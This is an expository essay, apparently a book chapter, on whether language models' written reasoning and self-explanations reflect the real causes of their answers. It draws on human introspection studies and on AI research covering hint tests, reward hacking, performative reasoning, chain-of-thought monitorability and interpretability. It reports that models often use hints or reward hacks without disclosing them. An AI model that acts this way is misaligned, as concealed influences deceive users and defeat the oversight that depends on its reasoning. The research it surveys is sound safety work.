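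*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a conversation with a program that had built a stack of three blocks. The user asked "why did you clear off that cube?" and the program printed "To put it on a large green cube". When the user asked why it had done that, it answered that it was stacking up the three blocks. The user asked "why did you do that?" once more, and it printed "Because you asked me to".

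SHRDLU carried out a command by setting a goal, which could call further goals. If it had to grasp one block while holding another, it would set the goal of getting rid of the block it was holding, then putting that block on the table, then moving its hand to an empty spot. It kept a record of these goals. When asked why it had put the block on the table, it went one step up the record and printed "To get rid of it". A second "why" took it up another step, to the block it had to grasp. To answer "how" questions, it went down the record.

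The goal the program reported was the goal that had called the action, and a different goal would have changed both the action and the answer. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, the program found no such event in its record and printed that it couldn't explain "a non-existent event". But it had limited information about itself. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it printed "I don't know", because the scene contained no example and the program couldn't inspect the code that determined what it could do.

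Nobody built a comparable answering routine into a language model. When a user asks why it did something, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. The real cause of the action may influence the explanation through attention, but this isn't guaranteed. Training on human writing and human ratings favours explanations that sound right, whether or not they are true.

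Developers could save an agent's written plans and have ordinary software answer "why" questions from the file, as SHRDLU did. The answers would match the file, but they would give the real reasons for the agent's actions only if the plans had governed those actions.

### How well people know their own reasons

Davidson allowed that people can be wrong about which of their reasons moved them. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning. Davidson thought people rarely accept evidence against their own account of their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often wrong about which reasons moved them, and may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices.

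In their best-known experiment, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

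Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed studies of attitude change, including one by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view in their essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, and so failed to report that it had changed. A control group remembered their earlier opinions correctly.

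According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behaviour using general theories about what causes what. For example, good quality seems a more plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings than its position on the right of a display. Such explanations will often be correct, because the real cause is often a plausible one. But an onlooker with the same theories could have given the same explanation, so a correct explanation doesn't by itself show that someone has access to the cause.

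In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested what people would say about choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions they reported later. Most of the time they explained a choice they had never made, which SHRDLU would not have done. One participant said he chose the woman because of her earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with ones for real choices and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

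The split-brain reports come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, known as P.S., a chicken claw on the right of his visual field and a snowy scene on the left. The picture of the claw reached only the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and the snowy scene reached only the right half. He then picked related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

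The experimenters knew that the snow had prompted the choice of the shovel, because they had arranged it. The case shows that someone can give a fluent explanation of an action without access to its cause. It can't show how often this happens in people with intact brains.

Critics have mostly attacked the stockings experiment. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have influenced shoppers through the reason they gave. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right, and each pair seemed slightly better than the last, they would have preferred the right-most pair because it seemed the best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that researchers have asked people to introspect on the causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. The effect of position also varies between studies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing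 an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments, with items ranging from highlighter pens to chairs, in which people favoured the middle.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews. The interview may have just made them remember the face better, and the researchers still concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly reliably what they are attending to if they think aloud while solving a problem. People who have to explain themselves afterwards are more likely to be working out what their reasons must have been.

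The experiments therefore support the claim that a sincere, confident and detailed explanation can be wrong about the cause, and that its wording may not reveal the error. This matters for understanding machines, but it doesn't show that people have no access to their own reasons.

### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the answer or action. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make this more exact for a model's written reasoning. They don't require it to report every computation in the network, only the factors that were causally important and how those factors led to the answer. They break this down into four conditions:

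1. **Causal relevance**: the steps make a difference to the answer. If we could replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, that step is irrelevant.
2. **Causal dependence**: the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning is not a cover for some other cause.
3. **Completeness**: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer.
4. **Soundness**: the steps follow the proper standards for the subject, such as the rules of arithmetic.

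A model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 should work out that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", the model might find the longest side correctly, then copy the false sum and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. This reasoning fails on dependence, because the answer does not depend on the calculation presented, and on completeness, because it omits the hint. The sum is also unsound.

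Now suppose there is no hint, and the model writes that the longest side is 16, but then adds 13 to the other two sides and correctly answers 30. The 16 was irrelevant to the answer, and the correction does not appear in the text. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of relevance, completeness and soundness. Dependence may still hold, because finding the longest side was a step towards the answer.

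A model might also have memorized that a 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30 and use that memory while working out the same result in writing. If both contribute to the answer, the written steps can meet the conditions of relevance and dependence, but they are incomplete because they leave out the memory.

Unlike the other three conditions, soundness isn't needed for a stated reason to be the real one. Suppose a model adds the two shorter sides to get the longest, which gives 17, and answers 34. If it really arrived at 34 this way, its reasoning is terrible but meets the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. These statements conflict, and the first is better. The unsound reasoning still correctly explains why the model answered 34, although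 soundness matters when deciding whether to trust that answer.

### Through the reasoning or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that influence takes from the prompt P to the answer A. In faithful reasoning, it passes through the chain of thought C, so that P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from P directly to A. They set three requirements:

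- **Sufficiency**: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has read the reasoning should have little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness**: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity**: A depends causally on C, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

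The first two are connected by the formula

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Suppose half of the prompts about the triangle contain the hint 30 and half contain the hint 32. The model always writes the same steps, stops before the total, and gives the hinted answer. Given only the steps, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. Given the prompt as well, the answer is certain, so H(A | P, C) is 0. The mutual information between prompt and answer, given the steps, is therefore 1 bit, which means that all the information that decided between 30 and 32 came from the prompt without passing through the written reasoning.

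But if the model adds a last line stating the total, such as "so the perimeter is 32", the reasoning fixes the answer and H(A | C) falls to 0. The mutual information can't be larger than H(A | C), so it falls to 0 too. The reasoning then counts as sufficient and complete, although it still doesn't mention the hint that produced the answer. Perfect sufficiency therefore guarantees completeness as Jia and colleagues define it, even though they call their three properties logically independent.

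Testing whether the stated reason is necessary for the answer may still expose the shortcut. If we change the last line to 30 and the model answers 32 anyway, the line did not produce the answer. Jia and colleagues point out that we have to intervene to establish this, because reading transcripts isn't enough.

A model's written reasoning can be necessary for its answer and still not be an honest explanation of it. Suppose the hint leads the model to write that the longest side is 15, so that 5 + 12 + 15 comes to 32. If we change the 15 to 13, the model answers 30. The hint now influences the answer through the reasoning, as the information-flow version requires, and all three of that version's conditions can be met. But the reader still can't tell that the 15 came from the hint. The reasoning is therefore incomplete by the standard of Barez and colleagues, which is more useful for finding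 out why the model went wrong.

Changing the reasoning can also alter the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, so deleting even an irrelevant passage might make the answer worse. The passage would then affect the answer, but not in the right way to be a reason for it, as with Davidson's climber. Replacing a step with a specific alternative is therefore a better test than deleting it, as with activations.

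### Do people meet this standard?

Stated reasons often don't meet all the conditions for being the real reason. P.S. said the shovel he had chosen was for cleaning out the chicken shed, but this explanation fails the condition of causal dependence because the picture of snow led him to choose it. If a shopper says she chose the right-most stockings because they seemed softer, her explanation can meet the conditions of relevance and causal dependence. It fails only on completeness, because it leaves out that their position made them seem softer. Much of the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics is about whether that omission matters.

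Whether it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person depends on which kind of explanation we are assessing. A model that explains itself after acting is in the same position as the shopper. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is more like thinking aloud, which gives a more reliable account of people's reasons than asking them afterwards.

The standard also depends on what people use the explanation for. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, and estimate that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning, either for a method or for a safety argument. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. These figures are approximate because the language model GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. Anyone who uses written reasoning to find a fault in a diagnostic system needs it to be right about the cause, even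 if a doctor might also have misreported the reasons for her diagnosis.

When the real reason for a person's decision matters enough, we also test their explanation. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the replies. An employer may sincerely say that he chose on experience, but if equally experienced applicants with other names get fewer interviews, his explanation is incomplete at best. Researchers run the same kind of test on a model when they add a hint to its prompt and check whether its answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

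## Experiments on whether written reasoning explains the answer

In a hint test, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then ask the same questions with a hint in each prompt, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is C. The hint often points to a wrong option, which the model would be unlikely to choose without it. When the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

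Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the hints change 40 of its answers. If the chain of thought mentions the hint for 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count towards the rate.

In the other 30 cases, the model's reasoning left out something that changed its answer, so anyone who relied on the text would have been wrong about why the model gave that answer. If faithful reasoning has to disclose every critical cause, these 30 chains of thought were unfaithful.

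The rate covers only the questions on which a planted hint worked, so it doesn't show that 75% of the model's reasoning is unfaithful. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that looking only at changed answers loses information. A hint might, for instance, make a model more confident of an answer it would have given anyway. A low rate also doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer, since the hint may have influenced it through them. And a model can mention a hint without admitting its influence. It might write that the professor favours C, say it will solve the problem independently, and then reach C by steps it would not have written without the hint.

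Chance can distort the rate too. If the software draws tokens at random, some answers will change between runs even without a hint. Suppose 4 of the 40 answers would have switched to the hinted option anyway, and none of those 4 chains of thought mentioned the hint. The hints then caused only 36 switches, so the rate is 10/36, or about 28%.

### Early tests and the six kinds of hint

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later work. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the order of the options. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and found that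 answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, scoring each by how much it depended on its written reasoning to produce an answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than others in its family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. But a large model could get a low score just because it was able to answer the question without writing out its reasoning.

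Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known hint test, on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took their questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and lists their six kinds of hint:

- **Sycophancy**: an authority, such as a professor, favours an answer.
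- **Consistency**: the prompt attributes an earlier answer to the model.
- **Visual pattern**: a pattern in the prompt marks the answer.
- **Metadata**: data attached to the question gives the answer away.
- **Grader hacking**: information about how the grader will score the question reveals the answer.
- **Unethical information**: the answer comes from a leaked or unauthorised source.

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rate a little, but the improvement soon levelled off.

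Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning taught models to use hints more often, but the models mentioned using them in less than 2% of cases. This is the most worrying result, because the models regularly used the hints to earn their reward and a reader of the transcripts would hardly ever have found out.

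Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models disclosed consistency hints least often, at 35.5%, followed by sycophancy hints at 53.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. We therefore shouldn't assume that the 25% Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet applies to other models or tests.

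Models also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, reports examples on problems from a university mathematics competition. Models sometimes made nonsensical leaps in their written solutions, then gave the correct answer without acknowledging the error.

### Clues that take work to use

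A model can use a professor's opinion without working anything out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder-to-use clues on questions that models could not feasibly answer without one. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

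Suppose a chemistry question comes with the clue that the answer is A if the fourth digit of 7,319 × 46 is even, and B if it is odd. A model that can't do this multiplication in its activations alone has to write out the steps to use the clue. A reader would notice a long multiplication in the middle of a chemistry problem, even if the model never explained why it was there.

Written reasoning can therefore leave out simple influences on a model and still reveal complicated ones. This makes it useful for detecting plans that take many steps, such as a break-in. It is less useful for detecting the coding agent that deletes a failing test, because a model may need no written reasoning to see that deleting a test will stop it from failing.

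Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* replicated work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models, using 11 models from six families. Every model chose the option suggested by a simple hint, without disclosing the hint, more often than it chose that option with no hint, though the size of the effect varied greatly. When using a hint required computation, the models chose the hinted option about as often as they would have without it. In both this study and METR's, models seldom used a clue that required working out without revealing it, but METR's models used such clues and said so, whereas Dhoot's mostly failed to use them.

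Šekrst (2026) notes in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. OpenAI reported lower monitorability in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), meaning that the model's reasoning gave monitors less information.

### Answers that models settle early

A model can also write pages of reasoning after it has, in effect, chosen its answer. To find out when this happens, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, took chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict the final answer from the reasoning up to various points. They compared three methods:

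1. **Probe**: a classifier predicted the answer from the model's activations so far.
2. **Forced answering**: the researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
3. **Monitor**: another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or reported that there was none yet.

Probes that read the activations for a single token did little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used a probe that combines activations from the whole text so far and weights some tokens more than others. If this probe and the forced answers predict the final answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer its text has not yet revealed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

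On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, so the model seems to have arrived at its answer as it wrote.

Boppana and colleagues measure this by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improve. As a simplified example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a whole chain of thought, while the monitor's rises from 0.25 to 0.95. The probe gains 0.1 and the monitor gains 0.7, a difference of 0.6. If both had risen from 0.3 to 0.9, the difference would be 0. For DeepSeek-R1, the measured difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on the harder GPQA-Diamond, so its reasoning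 there was still partly performative.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at the start, and that probability never fell. One of the questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same.

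The probe behaved differently when DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of code in Python 3. The model first favoured the output Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At its 38th step, the model identified a difference between the two versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

Boppana and colleagues found that in responses where the probe was confident throughout, about 2% of steps expressed a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in other responses. This difference is smaller than they suggest when they say that such changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. A phrase such as "wait, maybe I should reconsider" is therefore some evidence that the answer is still open, but it is not conclusive.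 It was also unclear whether the text or the activations changed first, because the order varied between models and sets of questions.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens, which supports the claim that much of the text was unnecessary. The probe and monitor differed less on the same questions for smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, probably because the questions were harder for those models.

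The results can be explained without pretence, although the word "theater" suggests it. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the other options in case one of them is better. Boppana and colleagues point to the training, which rewards correct answers and does little to discourage unnecessary text. A habit of writing too much would explain the "New World Order" response without any intention to mislead. The response is still misleading, because it reads as though the model has yet to find an answer that one could already predict with confidence.

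### What a model does after a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested what happens when a model's reasoning is changed, which predicting its answer early can't show. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers and put an error into one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. The model might ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

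If the model follows the error, its answer depends on that step. The table gives the percentage of edited chains of thought in which the model followed the error. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
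| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without edits, Gemma answered 86.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. A wrong step led to a wrong answer more often on the benchmarks where Gemma scored lower. Llama showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, followed errors less often in general and fit the pattern less closely.

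The sets also differed in the kind of error inserted, which alone could have produced the pattern. Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operations in GSM8K but inserted verbal errors in the other two, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. So they tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a harder set of arithmetic problems. With numerical errors, Gemma went wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the harder problems. With verbal errors, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%.

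Difficulty made a large difference with both kinds of error. In a statistical model of all their results, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. The kind of error still mattered on the harder arithmetic, where it changed the rate by 46 percentage points. The comparison within MMLU is cleaner because every subject had the same format and kinds of error. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

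Jia and Mu used software to classify the outcomes, then had two people check 500 of them without seeing the software's labels. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, the two people found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the software. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller than in the table. All three models are small by current standards, with fewer than 70 billion parameters each.

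When a model ignores an error in a step, this shows that it could reach the answer without that step, but the original step may still have been useful and true. Similarly, someone who sees "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" in their notes may redo the sum and write 30, even if they normally rely on their notes. Jia and Mu accept that their test measures only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes what happened inside the model.

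They also see a problem for monitoring. On easy tasks, the text may have little to do with the answer. On hard tasks it matters more, but the model may act on a mistaken step before a monitor can intervene. Intervening too late is a problem for preventing harm, but an investigator who reads the transcript after an incident can still benefit from finding the step that led the agent astray.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

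Finding the step that influenced the answer may be difficult, even when the reasoning as a whole matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps from a model's attempt at a competition geometry problem. In one, the model writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly and that it will check. In the other, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine checking. The first did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a sign error.

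They measured this by making the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

A = Q − V

where V is the proportion of continuations from before the step that end in the model's original final answer, and Q is the proportion from after it. For the step about point A, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52, or 0.42. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

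Only about 1.8% of the steps in mathematical answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, were consequential. Responses to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, and responses to easier problems did so less often, which fits Jia and Mu's results on difficulty.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the text. The best of these models scored one-ninth of the ceiling, the highest score that random error in the measurements would allow. Training models specially for the task raised scores to about half the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only to 10–20% of it on responses that ended in a correct one. The higher score may be partly due to an easy clue, because in many wrong responses the consequential step was the one that stated the final answer.

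These judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well people would do. But a person reading the two steps in the geometry problem would also have little evidence to judge by, because the text makes each step easy to understand without showing how much the answer depended on it.

The steps outside the 1.8% may still have contributed to the answer. Suppose a model has to evaluate part of a logical expression before it can evaluate the whole, and would do so correctly in every continuation. The probability of the final answer is then the same before and after the model writes that step, so the step's advantage is zero even though the answer depends on it. Advantage is better at finding where a response could have gone another way than at finding everything a correct answer requires.

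Du and colleagues used the same measure in a version of the hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting that the writer was not. The model judged the writer not to be in the wrong 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. The proportion of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The cue usually seems to have fixed the answer before the reasoning began. When that happens, a chain of thought can pass the hint test by mentioning the cue, even though none of its steps changed the model's answer.

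### What the final answer leaves out

Many users see only a model's final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which one of his 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. He searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

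The models differed widely. Hint-related words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of these words, although 93.0% of its chains of thought did.

Where related words appeared also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of the cases contained a related word in both the reasoning and the answer. When they used leaked or unauthorised information, 62.7% contained one only in the reasoning, so a user who saw just the answer would not have known where it came from.

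Keyword searches are a crude measure of acknowledgement because, as Young points out, they miss paraphrases. They can also overcount, since his lists include ordinary words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which could appear in a chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. Chains of thought are usually much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain one of these words, and the true gap could be smaller than 55.4%. However, this would hardly explain why GPT-OSS-120B's answers contain none of these words.

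Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception. If training rewards only the answer, a model may learn to mention the hint in its reasoning, where it is useful, but not in its answer, where it could look suspicious. He has not tested this. Whatever the cause, anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer should read its chain of thought as well as the answer, if the developer makes it available.

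### Why the measured rates disagree

The disclosure rates in these studies run from under 2% to almost 90%, and some of that variation comes from how disclosure was measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. One looked for set patterns of words, another combined this with judgements by language models, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. In *Lie to Me*, Young reports that the classifiers' overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

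If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me check" and then answers C, one classifier may count this as disclosure because the model mentions the professor, while another may not because the model doesn't say that the professor influenced its answer. Rates of 39% in one study and 50% in another may therefore reflect different ways of counting rather than a difference between the models.

However, some differences between models are real. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. A single model can also acknowledge some kinds of hints far more often than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of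 helpful ones. An average over both kinds would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

Researchers also disagree about what the rate measures. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a network's computation is spread over many activations and any readable account of it has to leave things out. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, they found that many of the chains of thought classed as unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation while answering. This is a little surprising, since Chen and colleagues found that the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that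 mentioned it. Limited computation may explain some omissions, but it can't explain all of them.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the written steps false. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint to choose option C and also finds a sound argument for it. A student who wants to learn why C is correct can use the argument and ignore the hint. But an investigator who wants to know why the model chose C rather than B needs to know about the hint, because without it the model would have chosen B.

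## Reading a model's internal activity, and its reports about itself

When a chain of thought leaves out the professor's hint, an investigator can look for the hint's influence in the model's activations, or ask the model about it afterwards. But the activations for a single token are thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the model's answer comes from the same system that left out the hint. Researchers therefore need ways to turn activations into words, and to check both those words and the model's reports about itself.

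### From activations to features

A single number in a model's activations rarely stands for one thing. Models seem to represent each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns for different concepts overlap. For example, in an activation with only two numbers, "dog" might be the pattern (1, 0), "bridge" (0, 1) and "Paris" (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.7, 0.7) could then represent either Paris or a mixture of dog and bridge. Paris is the more likely interpretation because it requires only one concept, and most concepts are irrelevant to any given passage.

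A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to real activations. It is a small network that researchers train to turn an activation h into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the activation from the list. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for active entries, and λ sets its size. In the example, the penalty is λ for Paris and 1.4λ for the mixture, so the autoencoder would learn to use Paris.

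Researchers call each entry in the long list a feature. They don't choose the features in advance, so they have to name each one afterwards, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge might represent that bridge, San Francisco or suspension bridges, so its name is a hypothesis, which tests on other inputs can support. For example, when researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. This suggests that "smallness" is a better name for the first feature than "the English word small".

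In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from one feature to another, which a list of features doesn't show. They built the graphs using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each node is a feature active on one particular prompt, and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another or to the output.

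For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "say a capital" to Austin. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a test of whether the model used the Texas features or simply associated Dallas with Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

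However, *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of the research, notes that the methods behind these graphs capture only part of a model's computation. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that one thing had no influence on another, although the Texas experiment is good evidence that the path it tested exists.

### How Claude adds

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. Children at school learn a different method. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

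Suppose the estimate is 92 and is never wrong by more than 4, so the answer must lie between 88 and 96. The other path establishes that the answer ends in 5, because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without either having to carry a digit.

When asked how it did the sum, Claude described the school method, including carrying the one. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model hadn't used it. Someone who trusted the explanation would also make wrong predictions. If an intervention made the last-digit path respond as if the second number ended in 0, while the estimate stayed near 92, a system that carried digits would add 6 and 0, carry nothing, and answer 86. The parallel paths would answer 96, the number between 88 and 96 that ends in 6.

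The model had to become good at addition to predict text that contains sums, and it could learn to explain addition from people who explain the school method. Its explanation could therefore differ from its real method without the model hiding anything. Whether it could have reported its real method depends on which of its internal states it can talk about.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter what the model says, either immediately or later in the text:

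J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 ordinary passages. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. This produces a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts.

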